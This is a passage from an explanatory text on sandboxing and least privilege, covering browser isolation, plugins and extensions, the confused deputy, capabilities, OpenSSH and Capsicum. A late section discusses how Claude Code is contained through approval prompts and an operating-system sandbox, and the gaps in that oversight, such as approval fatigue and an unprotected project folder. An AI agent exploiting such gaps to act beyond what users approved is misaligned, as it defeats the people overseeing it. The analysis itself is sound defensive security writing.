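| Where the decoder runs and how | Untrustworthy input | Unsafe language | High privilege | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ in the browser process | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C++ in a sandboxed process | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
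| Rust in the browser process | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C++ in the browser process, for images that provably come from Google | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the decoder runs in a sandbox, the browser process receives a bitmap, which is little more than a width, a height and a list of pixels. An attacker who takes over the decoder can still send a malformed bitmap, but safe code for reading a bitmap is much easier to write than safe code for reading a PNG. On Android, where starting another process takes a lot of resources, Chromium has used a GIF decoder written in Java, a safe language.

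Some of Chromium's own code breaks the rule, as the project acknowledges. Its network process on Windows is written in C++, handles a lot of untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox by default.

An image decoder on Samsung phones had all three properties, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of flaws that attackers exploited in 2025. The decoder was written in C++ and ran without its own sandbox inside a system service that scanned the phone's pictures, including those that WhatsApp had downloaded. A single memory bug therefore gave attackers access to every image and video in the phone's media store.

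### Isolating one library at a time

Site Isolation does not protect the parts of a site from each other. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) gave an example in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*. An attacker publishes a page on sites.google.com, where anyone can publish pages, with a video that exploits a bug in the browser's video decoder. The page belongs to the same site as the victim's Gmail, so the two may share a renderer. If they do, the attacker could read and send the victim's mail. Narayan and colleagues put an old decoder bug back into Firefox and Chrome, and a video on such a page triggered it in both browsers, even with Site Isolation on in Chrome.

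RLBox is a tool for putting individual libraries inside Firefox into sandboxes. A library is ready-made code, often written by outside developers. One example is libjpeg, which decodes JPEG images. Decoders are good candidates for sandboxing because they need very few privileges. An attacker who takes over an isolated image decoder can at worst change how images look. Isolating the JavaScript engine would achieve little, because an attacker who controls it can do anything the page can do.

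RLBox creates a separate sandbox for each combination of renderer, library, origin and type of content. A single sandbox for all the libraries would be simpler, but a bug in a rarely used audio decoder could then give an attacker control of the library that decompresses web pages. The attacker could use that control to alter a page's scripts.

#### Checking what comes back

Firefox's developers wrote the code that calls libjpeg on the assumption that libjpeg would work as intended. Suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels high, with one byte per pixel, so it fills 5,000 bytes of the renderer's memory. As libjpeg decodes the image, it reports which row it has reached. The renderer multiplies the row number by the width to find where to put the pixels, so row 49, the last one, starts at byte 4,900.

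If an attacker has taken over libjpeg, it may report row 80. The renderer would then write the pixels at byte 8,000, which is 3,000 bytes past the end of the image, and may overwrite other data. The sandbox has kept libjpeg out of the renderer's memory, but the renderer has become a confused deputy, damaging its own memory on the attacker's behalf.

Checking that the row number is below 50 is not enough if libjpeg can also write to the memory that holds it. Another thread in the sandbox could change the number between the check and the multiplication, just as the file "foo" changed after the monitor had approved it. The renderer has to make its own copy of the number and check that, or confirm that the original has not changed when it uses the number.

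Developers who look for these places by hand will miss some, and Narayan and colleagues say they made many such mistakes themselves. RLBox marks every value that comes out of a sandbox as tainted, which is a simple form of information-flow control. Until a developer adds a check, the compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value in a way that could endanger the renderer. The pixels can go straight to the screen because any list of bytes makes a valid picture, though possibly the wrong one.

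RLBox finds the places that need a check, but a developer has to write the checks. Across six libraries, it found 100 such places, which needed 35 different checks of a few lines each. Narayan and colleagues found writing these checks the hardest part of the work, because the developer has to know which values make sense. A wrong check can make the boundary fail, so the checks are part of the trusted computing base.

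In tests on 11 websites, sandboxing with software fault isolation, based on Native Client, increased page load times by 3 per cent and peak memory use by 25 per cent. Sandboxing with separate processes increased load times by 13 per cent and memory use by 18 per cent. Keeping the slowdown to 13 per cent required reserving a processor core for the sandboxes and having them wait in a loop for urgent calls. Without these measures, the slowdown was 167 per cent, because an image decoder exchanges many short calls with the renderer.

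The version released to the public in Firefox used WebAssembly instead of Native Client. The first library it sandboxed was one for shaping fonts, and it creates a new sandbox for each font.

### Exploited flaws in 2025 and 2026

These designs have not stopped attackers from finding bugs in browsers. International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts eight Chrome flaws in 2025 that attackers exploited before Google fixed them, and another eight in 2026 by 9 November. The 2026 flaws include bugs in the JavaScript engine and in the code that handles XML and page styles. Underhill's *Google's Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026) reported the sixth on 4 September. Five days later, Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) reported one more, which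 Google fixed in an update covering 230 vulnerabilities.

Browsers nevertheless make up a shrinking share of the total. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 exploited flaws of this kind across all products in 2025. Fewer than 10 per cent were in browsers, a historical low, and they take this as a sign that the hardening is working. They add that some browser attacks may have gone unseen because attackers have become better at hiding. Their figure means at most eight browser flaws, but the other count has eight in Chrome alone, without Safari or Firefox, so the two counts probably classify some flaws differently.

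How attackers escaped the sandbox is better evidence. Charrier and colleagues found that all the escapes they identified in 2025 exploited something specific to the operating system or the hardware, rather than a general flaw in the browser sandbox. Several went through graphics drivers, which web pages can reach because the browser lets them draw on the graphics processor. On Windows, Chrome's message-passing code failed to check for a special value, which let a hijacked renderer gain access to more privileged processes. Attackers have been trying to break the separation between processes, which Reis and colleagues had assumed the operating system would enforce.

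One attack on phones combined a flaw in Chrome's renderer with flaws in a graphics library and the Linux kernel. In a browser that ran as a single process with the user's rights, the renderer flaw alone would have been enough to reach the user's files. Each flaw in such a chain counts separately in the yearly totals, so the totals can rise even if the number of successful attacks does not.

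## What happened to plugins that shared their host's privileges?

Chrome's sandbox was built for web pages, but browsers also ran plugins, which are modules, often from another company, that a program loads to add a feature. Krzyzanowski names Adobe Flash, Adobe Reader and Java as common browser plugins. Many plugins were native machine code that ran with all the user's rights, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could reach the user's files without escaping from a renderer.

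### ActiveX

ActiveX controls were small Windows programs that a web page could ask Microsoft's Internet Explorer to download and run. Microsoft's guide for developers, *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls* (Johns, 1996), warned that a control could do anything, including damage the user's system. Java dealt with this danger by restricting the program, but Microsoft chose to identify the program's author. Before installing a control, Internet Explorer checked its digital signature, which shows who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

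A certificate for signing controls cost an individual $20 a year and a company $400. Users could tick a box to accept everything from a particular signer in future. Internet Explorer checked the signature only when it first installed a control. After that, it treated the control as safe to load, even if the user had agreed to install it unsigned.

If the mail converter had been a signed control, the user would have known its author's name, but it could still have read the mailbox and sent it to anyone. In an online debate, Li Gong, who worked on Java's security, challenged ActiveX's defenders to explain how to set up Windows 95 so that a control could use files in one temporary directory and no others. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), which reports on a meeting of twenty invited experts, confirmed that nothing outside a control could restrict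 its privileges.

Signatures were supposed to deter attackers by making them traceable. The O'Reilly book *Web Security and Commerce* describes how the programmer Fred McLain lost his signing credentials after he published a hostile control called Internet Exploder. The book also notes that a running control could erase the evidence of where it came from. The name on a certificate could also be wrong, as when the certificate company VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor in January 2001 (CERT Coordination Center, 2001).

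The workshop's experts nevertheless thought signatures protected against deliberately hostile controls as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and they knew of very few such controls. They worried more about attackers misusing legitimate ones. For example, O'Reilly's book imagines a computer company that signs a control for deleting temporary files. The web page specifies which file to delete, so an attacker can put the same control on another page and name a file that Windows needs. The control becomes a confused deputy, and its signature still identifies the computer company as its signer.

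Microsoft responded by letting developers mark a control as "safe for scripting", a promise that no web page could make the control do harm, whatever instructions the page gave and in whatever order. Johns admitted that making this promise scared him, even though his own example was simple and never touched the user's files. The CERT Coordination Center workshop concluded that each scriptable control in effect had to implement its own sandbox.

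Even after a developer published a corrected version of a control, an attacker could still offer the old version to anyone who trusted its signer, because the old signature remained valid. Microsoft provided a setting called the kill bit, which stopped Internet Explorer from loading a particular control, but somebody first had to discover that the control was dangerous.

Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015. CIO's *Microsoft nixes ActiveX add-on technology in new Edge browser* quotes Microsoft as saying that newer web standards had greatly reduced the need for it. Microsoft waited until April 2025 to turn off ActiveX controls by default in the Windows versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio. Patel (2025) announced that change in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365*, citing the technology's deep access to system resources.

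### Java applets

Sun Microsystems released the Java language in 1995, along with HotJava, a browser that could run small Java programs, called applets, from web pages. Netscape soon added applets to its own browser, the market leader. An applet ran in the same process as trusted Java code, and the rules of the language were supposed to keep the two apart. A Java program cannot make up a memory address. It can use only objects that other code has given it, and only the parts of them that their authors made public. Before Java's libraries opened a file or a network connection, a component called the Security Manager checked whether the applet was allowed to do so.

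One reason for running plugins in the same process as their host was that calls between processes were slow. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues (1997), in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, found that Java programs crossed between applet code and system code about 30,000 times per second of processor time. They estimated that separate processes would have made these programs run seven to nine times slower. The estimate combines measurements from different machines and doesn't account for developers redesigning the programs to cross less often, as they usually do when crossings are slow.

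#### The flaws of 1996

*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) reported many ways for an applet to break the rules in HotJava and Netscape. Some were simple oversights. For example, HotJava kept its network settings in public variables, so an applet could send the user's web traffic through an attacker's computer, which could read and alter anything unencrypted.

Another flaw was in how the browser enforced the rule that an applet could connect only to the server it came from. The browser's Security Manager looked up the addresses of the applet's server and the target computer, and allowed the connection if the two lists had an address in common. However, the applet chose the target's name, and an attacker who controlled that name could supply a false list of addresses. Because the check relied on the attacker's information, an applet loaded by a user behind a company firewall could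 attack the company's internal machines.

The most serious flaw came from a difference between Java and bytecode, the compiled form in which applets are distributed. The Java language prohibited a certain way of creating a class loader, the component that determines which code a name refers to, but the program that checked bytecode accepted it. An applet with its own class loader could make two pieces of code treat the same object as different types. One piece could then change parts of the object that the other had marked private. This broke the rule that all the other protection depended on, and the applet could even change the Security Manager's variables.

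Dean and colleagues judged the Security Manager by Anderson's three requirements and found weaknesses under each. The class loader attack showed that it was not tamper-proof. Nobody could verify it, because Java had no precise definition of what a program means. It was not always invoked, because Java's library programmers had to remember to call it before each dangerous operation. If they forgot, the applet got access, whereas a fail-safe default would have denied it. Java also had no identified trusted computing base, since security depended on code scattered throughout the system.

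They concluded that Java would be hard to secure in its existing form, and suspected that rival systems would have looked just as bad under the same scrutiny.

#### Stack inspection

The original rules also prevented applets from opening any files, so nobody could write a word processor as an applet. Netscape and Microsoft wanted to grant signed applets particular privileges, but they then had to decide whose privileges should count when trusted and untrusted code call each other.

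Their solution, stack inspection, uses the call stack, the list of function calls that have not yet finished. Suppose an applet asks a trusted font library to draw some text, and the library has to read a font file. The library first enables its file-reading privilege, and Java records this in the library's entry on the stack. The file code then searches the stack, starting with the most recent call. It allows the request if it finds an entry with the privilege enabled before it finds any code that may not have the privilege, and refuses if it finds such code first.

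| Who called whom | What the search finds first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applet → file code | The applet, which may not read files | Refused |
| Applet → font library → file code | The library's enabled privilege | Allowed |
| Applet → font library → another applet function → file code | The applet function | Refused |

The last row shows a luring attack, in which an applet gets a trusted library to call it back while a privilege is enabled. The search stops at the applet function, so the callback can't use the library's privilege. But the search would still allow the library to open any file the applet named and return the contents, so the library's code has to limit what it does on the applet's behalf.

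If the search reached the end of the stack without finding either kind of entry, Netscape refused the request, following least privilege, while Microsoft allowed it. Wallach and colleagues thought Microsoft's choice might be easier for developers because existing trusted programs would run unchanged.

#### The end of the Security Manager

OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from Java's developers to retire the Security Manager, describes how the Security Manager's scope grew. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of core library code, so adding checks to them was feasible. To limit the damage from bugs, Java 1.2 extended least privilege to all code, including programs that users had installed themselves. Application developers then had to work out every permission their programs needed. Even a developer who wanted to restrict only which files a program could read had to list everything else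 it did, because the Security Manager could not allow all operations except one.

Stack inspection made this harder. If a library needed a permission, the application calling it usually needed the permission too, since both were on the call stack. The library's author could avoid this by enabling the privilege explicitly, but few developers wanted to learn the complicated rules for doing so safely. Granting every permission was easier. Mullan and Buckley (2024) report in *JEP 486* that only a tiny number of applications turned the Security Manager on, and that in their experience most of those blindly granted all permissions.

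Java's developers had to maintain the Security Manager's checks whether or not anyone used them. More than 1,000 methods checked for permission, and more than 1,200 had to enable extra privileges for themselves. For example, the date and time library needed its own permission to read Java's time-zone file when the application calling it was not allowed to read files. The Security Manager had about 4,000 tests.

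Java 17 began warning people who used the Security Manager, and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. Java 24 disabled it permanently. By then browsers no longer ran applets, and Java 26 removed the applet programming interface, as InfoQ (2026) reported in March. For anyone who needs to confine a Java program, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own controls, all of which work from outside the process.

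The Security Manager's maintainers had an interest in removing it, but their explanation of why developers avoided it is convincing. Even if every check had worked, few programs would have had a useful policy for it to enforce.

### NPAPI and Flash

Netscape's plugin interface, NPAPI, dates from 1995 and became the standard way to add native code to browsers other than Internet Explorer. Chrome's designers put plugins in separate processes in 2008 but left them outside the sandbox, because existing plugins expected full access to the computer. A video plugin, for instance, might also use the camera and install its own updates.

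Google announced in 2013 that it would phase out NPAPI, and it removed the interface from Chrome in 2015. Firefox followed in 2017, with an exception for Flash, which many sites still used for video and games. Google had already worked with Adobe to move Flash to a newer interface that let Chrome run it in a sandbox. The sandbox limited what an attacker could do with a bug in Flash, but it did not prevent new bugs. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020 and began blocking Flash content in January 2021.

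Adobe explained that open web standards, including WebAssembly, could now do most of what plugins had done. Microsoft had given a similar reason for dropping ActiveX. Browser makers had known for years that plugins were dangerous, but removing them would have broken much of the web until pages had another way to play video and run games.

### Browser extensions

Browser extensions, which are programs that change how the browser works, for example by blocking advertisements or filling in passwords, survived. Most are written in JavaScript. Firefox extensions originally ran with all the user's rights. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), Barth, Felt and colleagues examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 did not need such extensive privileges. Firefox could not simply remove the excess privileges, because 19 of the 25 used more powerful programming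 interfaces than their work required.

Chrome adopted the design that Barth, Felt and colleagues proposed. Each extension has a manifest file that lists the permissions it requests. The extension has two main parts. Content scripts read and change web pages but have few other privileges, while a core holds the extension's permissions and exchanges messages with the scripts. A hostile page that takes over a content script still has to make the core misuse its permissions.

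Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested this design in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012). They reviewed 100 extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. The design mostly succeeded against direct attacks from web pages, but it did less against attackers on the network, who could alter any script an extension downloaded over an unencrypted connection. The researchers calculated that banning such scripts, along with code embedded in an extension's HTML pages, would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities. Google introduced similar restrictions in the second version of its manifest format.

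Manifest V3, the current version, requires extensions to include all their code in the package they submit to Google's store, so that reviewers can see what will run. It also stops most extensions from pausing each network request to decide what to do with it. An ad blocker must instead give the browser a list of rules to apply. Developers of ad blockers objected that a list cannot express everything their programs used to do.

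None of this prevents someone else from taking control of a trusted extension. Cyberhaven, which helps employers stop leaks of confidential data, had an extension with about 400,000 users. On 24 December 2024, an attacker tricked a Cyberhaven employee into granting access to the company's Chrome store account. The attacker then published a new version that stole cookies and login details. It passed the store's review, and browsers installed it automatically until Cyberhaven had it removed about a day later.

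Users had approved the extension's permissions when an honest company controlled it, and those permissions carried over to the attacker's version. Least privilege would have helped only a little, because an extension that looks for leaks has to see what employees do on web pages. With ActiveX, an attacker could use an old version with a flaw that the author had since fixed, whereas Cyberhaven's customers were at risk because their browsers promptly installed the latest version.

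### Figma's change of sandbox

Figma, a browser-based design tool, could learn from these failures when it introduced plugins in 2019. A plugin might rename hundreds of layers in a drawing or fill a mock-up with sample text. Such a plugin needed access to the open document, but not to the user's Figma account or the rest of the web page.

Figma's engineers considered running each plugin in an iframe, a separate page embedded in Figma's own. This would have used the browser's well-tested boundary, but plugins would have needed to exchange messages with Figma to read or change anything. Copying a large document into the iframe was slow, and requesting it piece by piece made plugins hard to write, especially for designers with little programming experience.

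Another option was to compile a separate JavaScript interpreter to WebAssembly and run the plugin inside it. Plugins could then call Figma's functions directly, but they would run more slowly and be harder to debug. Figma instead chose the Realms shim, a library that used the browser's own JavaScript engine. The shim gave the plugin a fresh set of basic objects and hid the browser's functions from it.

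This approach had a weakness similar to that of Java applets. Plugin code and Figma's code ran in the same engine, so the sandbox depended on never giving a plugin the wrong object. JavaScript code can often use a single ordinary host object to reach the functions that the sandbox is meant to hide. Within months of the launch, security researchers reported ways to escape the Realms shim, and Figma switched to QuickJS, an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

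In QuickJS, a plugin's objects are only bytes in the interpreter's memory, so the plugin cannot hold a direct reference to one of Figma's objects. Figma had designed its plugin interface to work with different sandboxes, so developers did not have to rewrite their plugins when the sandbox was replaced.

The final design also kept the iframe for a plugin's buttons and menus. Code in the iframe can use the network but can't access the document directly. It can exchange messages with the code in QuickJS, which has access to the document but not the network, so a malicious plugin could still pass a confidential drawing to the iframe and send it out. The sandbox protects the user's account and Figma's own code much better than it protects the open file.

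### CrowdStrike

A component can also crash its host when no attacker is involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security product for businesses, includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, where it can monitor programs as they start and is harder for malware to switch off. Microsoft had certified the driver, but CrowdStrike frequently sent out configuration files that specified what suspicious behaviour the driver should look for, and these took effect without a new certification.

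On 19 July 2024, one of these files made the driver look for a twenty-first input value when it had received only 20, so the driver read past the end of the list and crashed the kernel. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through, and the company had sent it to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Because the driver loaded early, many crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

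Chromium's Rule of 2 might not have prevented this. The driver was written in an unsafe language and ran with high privilege, but its configuration files would count as trustworthy input under the rule because they came from the driver's maker. One of the files was wrong, even though nobody had tampered with them.

Moving the product out of the kernel would limit such a mistake to a crash in one process. Apple began moving security products out of the Mac's kernel in 2019. In June 2025, Microsoft announced that in July it would give selected security companies a private preview of a way to run their products outside the Windows kernel. Windows will then have to give those products a reliable view of what other programs are doing and protect them from malware that tries to shut them down.

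## How is a component given some authority without all of it?

A sandbox that blocks everything is easy to specify but useless. The mail converter has to read an attachment, and a Figma plugin has to change the open document, so the host must give them some of its own authority. This is hard because one program often acts for several people with different rights.

### The compiler and the billing file

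In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. To record which language features people used, the compiler also wrote to a file called STAT in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

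SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had checked the compiler's rights correctly. The user had no right to write to BILL, but nothing in the request showed that the compiler was acting for the user and not for Tymshare. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the user but had no way to specify whose authority a request should use.

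An obvious repair is to make the compiler inspect the file name, but Hardy found a problem with every version of this:

- If the compiler refuses to write outside the user's own directory, it blocks people who have good reasons to put their output elsewhere.
- If it refuses to write to SYSX, it blocks anyone who is entitled to use that directory. The name SYSX also did not exist when the programmer wrote this part of the compiler.
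- If it refuses to write to BILL, the other sensitive files in SYSX are still at risk, and somebody has to update the compiler whenever a new one appears.

The compiler could instead check whether the user could have opened the file on their own. MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* explain why this is difficult on Unix. The compiler would have to check the permissions on the file and on every directory above it, and an attacker could replace the file between the check and the write, as with "foo" earlier.

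The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. Tymshare later added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than those two options. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Joining the name to the right

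Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would use its own capability for statistics and the user's for debugging output, and would not need any file names.

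| What the compiler is writing | If the system checks the compiler's rights | If the compiler uses capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, to STAT | Allowed | Allowed, with the compiler's own capability |
| Debugging output, to the user's file | Allowed | Allowed, with the user's capability |
| Debugging output, to BILL | Allowed, which destroys the records | Impossible, because the user has no capability to pass |
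| Debugging output, to a file in SYSX that this user may edit | Allowed | Allowed, with the user's capability |

A ban on the name SYSX would correct the third row but break the fourth.

Unix already has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The program cannot make up a valid descriptor, but it can pass one to another process. The mail program did this when it opened an attachment and passed the descriptor to the converter.

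Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them, such as the compiler's licence. MIT gives browser cookies as another example, because the browser sends them no matter which site's script caused the request.

Capabilities do not entirely prevent confusion. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that a program can still misuse its authority if it tries all its capabilities until one works. The program has to remember what each capability is for, which is easier when the capability arrives with the request.

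### Objections to capabilities

Most systems use access lists, which record who may use each file. The owner can withdraw someone's access by deleting an entry, but nobody can take back a capability that another program already holds. The standard solution is to lend access through a forwarding program. Suppose the mail program wants to let the converter use the address book for one job. It gives the converter a capability for a small forwarder, which passes requests on to the address book. When the job ends, the mail program turns off the forwarder, and the converter's capability and any copies it gave away stop working.

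Miller and colleagues trace the use of a forwarder to 1974. The forwarder adds a step to each request, although later systems avoided most of the delay by caching its target. The mail program also has to use the forwarder from the start, because a capability it hands over directly stays valid.

Another objection is that programs can give their capabilities to each other. In their work on Java, Wallach and colleagues argued that any two programs able to exchange references could share privileges without the system's involvement. Miller and colleagues reply that a program can pass a capability only to something it can already reach, so the host can prevent sharing by keeping the two programs unconnected. This works if the system handles capabilities separately from ordinary data. If a capability is just a secret number, a program can copy it into any message, so the designers need further protection.

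Capabilities make it harder to audit who can reach a file. An administrator can read a file's access list to see who may open it, but capabilities are scattered among running programs. Listing the capabilities one program holds shows what that program could do, but finding every program that can reach a particular file means searching them all. However, an access list can also be misleading. The one for BILL would not have named the users who could reach that file through the compiler.

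The biggest problem with capabilities has been getting them adopted, because most existing software opens files by name. Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of the operating system, as they were in KeyKOS, which his company developed. He reported that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. People who have to keep their present operating system get little benefit from this.

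### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network, shows how much designers can limit a component's authority using ordinary Unix features. Its server checks passwords and starts sessions for other users, so it needs the rights of the superuser, the account that can do almost anything. With those rights, a bug in the code that reads network messages could let a stranger take control of the whole computer without logging in.

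Filtering system calls would not solve this, because the server should be able to open a session only after a successful login, and the filter has no information about whether the login succeeded.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server in two. A privileged process, the monitor, carries out a short list of operations. An unprivileged process handles the network traffic and has to ask the monitor for anything that needs special rights. It runs under an otherwise unused account and sees an empty directory in place of the file system. A login with a password works like this:

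1. The monitor starts the unprivileged process, which begins reading what the user's computer sends.
2. The unprivileged process needs some numbers to set up encryption. They are in a file it cannot open, so it asks the monitor for them.
3. The server has to prove its identity. The unprivileged process sends the monitor a digest of the messages so far, and the monitor returns a signature but keeps the private key to itself.
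4. The unprivileged process passes on the user's name, and the monitor replies whether that user may log in.
5. The unprivileged process passes on the password, and the monitor checks it.
6. If the password is right, the unprivileged process hands the monitor the state of the connection, including the encryption keys, and exits. The monitor starts a new process that has the user's rights and continues the connection.
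7. The new process asks for a terminal, which only the superuser can create. The monitor creates one and passes back a file descriptor for it.

The monitor accepts only requests that are valid at the current stage and shuts down if it receives any other. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process cannot skip the password check, because the monitor does that check itself. The attacker also cannot steal the private key, because no request returns it.

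The monitor has only 900 lines, but it depends on other code for authentication and cryptography. Counting libraries, about 8,400 of 26,000 lines still run with special privileges. Provos and colleagues estimated that if bugs are spread evenly, two thirds of them will no longer give an attacker extra rights. Better evidence comes from five serious real flaws they examined, including one in an outside compression library. They found that the new design would have contained all five, some of which were unknown when they built it.

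Privilege separation added no noticeable delay to OpenSSH, where a login without compression took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. A hijacked process can still connect to other computers on the local network, and the design assumes that the kernel has no exploitable bugs. Privilege separation is now mandatory, according to the notes supplied with OpenSSH.

### Capsicum

OpenSSH needs superuser rights to set up its unprivileged process, so an ordinary program cannot confine part of itself in the same way. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes an extension to FreeBSD, a Unix system, that lets any program confine part of itself. A process makes one system call to enter "capability mode", and neither it nor its child processes can leave. The process can no longer open files by their full names or make new connections to network addresses, so it has to work with the descriptors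 it already holds and any that other processes pass to it.

An ordinary file descriptor can give a program more rights than it needs. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore wraps descriptors in capabilities with about 60 separate rights, which a program can reduce but not extend.

A capability can also cover a directory and everything under it. Capsicum then forbids "..", the Unix name for the directory above, even in a path that would stay inside the permitted area. Otherwise two cooperating processes could move directories while the kernel was following the path, and so reach files outside that area.

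Watson and colleagues first tried Capsicum on tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic and has had many security bugs. It opens what it needs at the start and then processes packets in a loop, so two extra lines of code were enough to put the loop in capability mode. But when they inspected the result, they found that tcpdump could still read what the user typed. It could also no longer look up computers' names, because the code for this opened its settings file only when first used. They fixed both problems with small changes.

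Capsicum's developers added 409 lines to the compression program gzip to split it into two processes, one of them sandboxed. The new version ran faster at first because they had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level into the sandbox. Chromium needed only about 100 lines to use Capsicum, compared with 22,350 for its Windows sandbox. The 100 lines exclude Capsicum's own code in the kernel, and Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into processes.

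According to MIT, by 2014 FreeBSD included Capsicum by default, but only a handful of programs used it, and Linux had not adopted it. Capsicum also controls only what the kernel manages. If a program has a connection to the software that draws windows on the screen, Capsicum cannot limit the requests the program sends to that software.

### CHERI

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, applies capabilities to memory. In a CHERI program, a pointer records the range of memory it can access and the operations it permits. A hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to forge or alter the pointer by writing it as ordinary data.

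On a CHERI processor, the renderer's pointer could be limited to the picture's memory. The processor would then stop the hijacked image decoder in the Firefox example from making the renderer write past the end of the picture. A false row number inside the picture would still scramble it. CHERI needs new processors as well as recompiled software, so the adoption problem extends to hardware.

### Asking the user

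All these designs need someone to decide which rights a component should have. If the developers cannot decide in advance, they often ask the user.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested how well this worked on phones. At the time, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online. They also watched 25 people install apps, without telling them the study was about security.

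In each group, 17 per cent looked at the permissions. In the observed group, that was four of 24 people, so the true share could be between 5 and 37 per cent. Another 42 per cent of the observed group did not know the list existed. Three people said they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps having access to her location until she saw how many requested it.

Only 3 per cent of survey respondents answered all three questions about the meaning of permissions correctly, though the marking was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly right. People also did poorly on a more practical question. When asked whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, only nine of 25 people answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To be sure that an app could not do something, a user had to know which of Android's 134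 permissions were missing from the app's list.

The study did not measure how many harmful apps people installed as a result. It also covers only permission lists shown at installation, and Android has since moved requests for sensitive permissions to when an app is running. Felt and colleagues noted that people also click through warnings that interrupt a task. They suggested looking for designs without warnings, such as building the permission into something the user is already doing. Chromium's file picker works this way, because the user's click both identifies a file and grants access to it, as a capability does.

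This is harder with an agent, because the user asks for a result and the model chooses the steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally read files freely but asked for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users had approved about 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

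The explanation is plausible, but the approval rate cannot confirm it. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, five of them harmful, and refuse 70. The approval rate is 93 per cent whether they refused all five harmful prompts or approved them all. Anthropic does not say what share of the requests was harmful. Many were probably harmless, since most users are programmers who have asked for help with their own code. A better test would deliberately add harmful requests and count how often users refuse them. Felt and colleagues came closer to measuring attention because they watched people and questioned them afterwards.

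Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude Code act without asking permission about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often. They may have stopped paying attention to permission prompts, or found it more useful to watch the work as a whole. Watching helps only if they notice a mistake before it does damage.

Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, Claude Code can change files in the project folder without asking, but cannot use the network by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84 per cent, so most of the earlier prompts concerned actions that a fixed rule could handle. The figure does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It also does not show whether Claude Code does less harm, since approving every action automatically would eliminate prompts altogether.

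The sandbox improves security because it blocks network access even when the user is not paying attention. It does not protect the project folder, where the agent can now change files without anyone approving each change.

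## Can an untrusted component's work be checked instead of confined?

A host that confines a component still has to decide whether to use the component's output, such as Claude Code's changes to a project or the mail converter's pictures. Sometimes the host can let the component use any method and test the result before relying on it.

Checking an untrusted component's work instead of confining it makes sense when testing the result is much easier than producing it. Suppose someone needs two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,633. Dividing by each prime number in turn would give them the answer on the 24th attempt, with 89. If a stranger tells them the answer is 89 and 97, they can confirm it with a single multiplication, without having to trust the stranger. But the test has to cover every requirement. If it didn't require both numbers to be larger than 1, it would also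 accept 1 and 8,633.

Many jobs have no such test. The mail program can check that the converter has returned a well-formed picture, but the obvious way to check that the picture matches the attachment is to convert the attachment again with a trusted program. If the mail program had a trusted program for this, it wouldn't need the converter. Designers have had more success checking a component's code before running it, as Native Client's validator did.

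### Proof-carrying code

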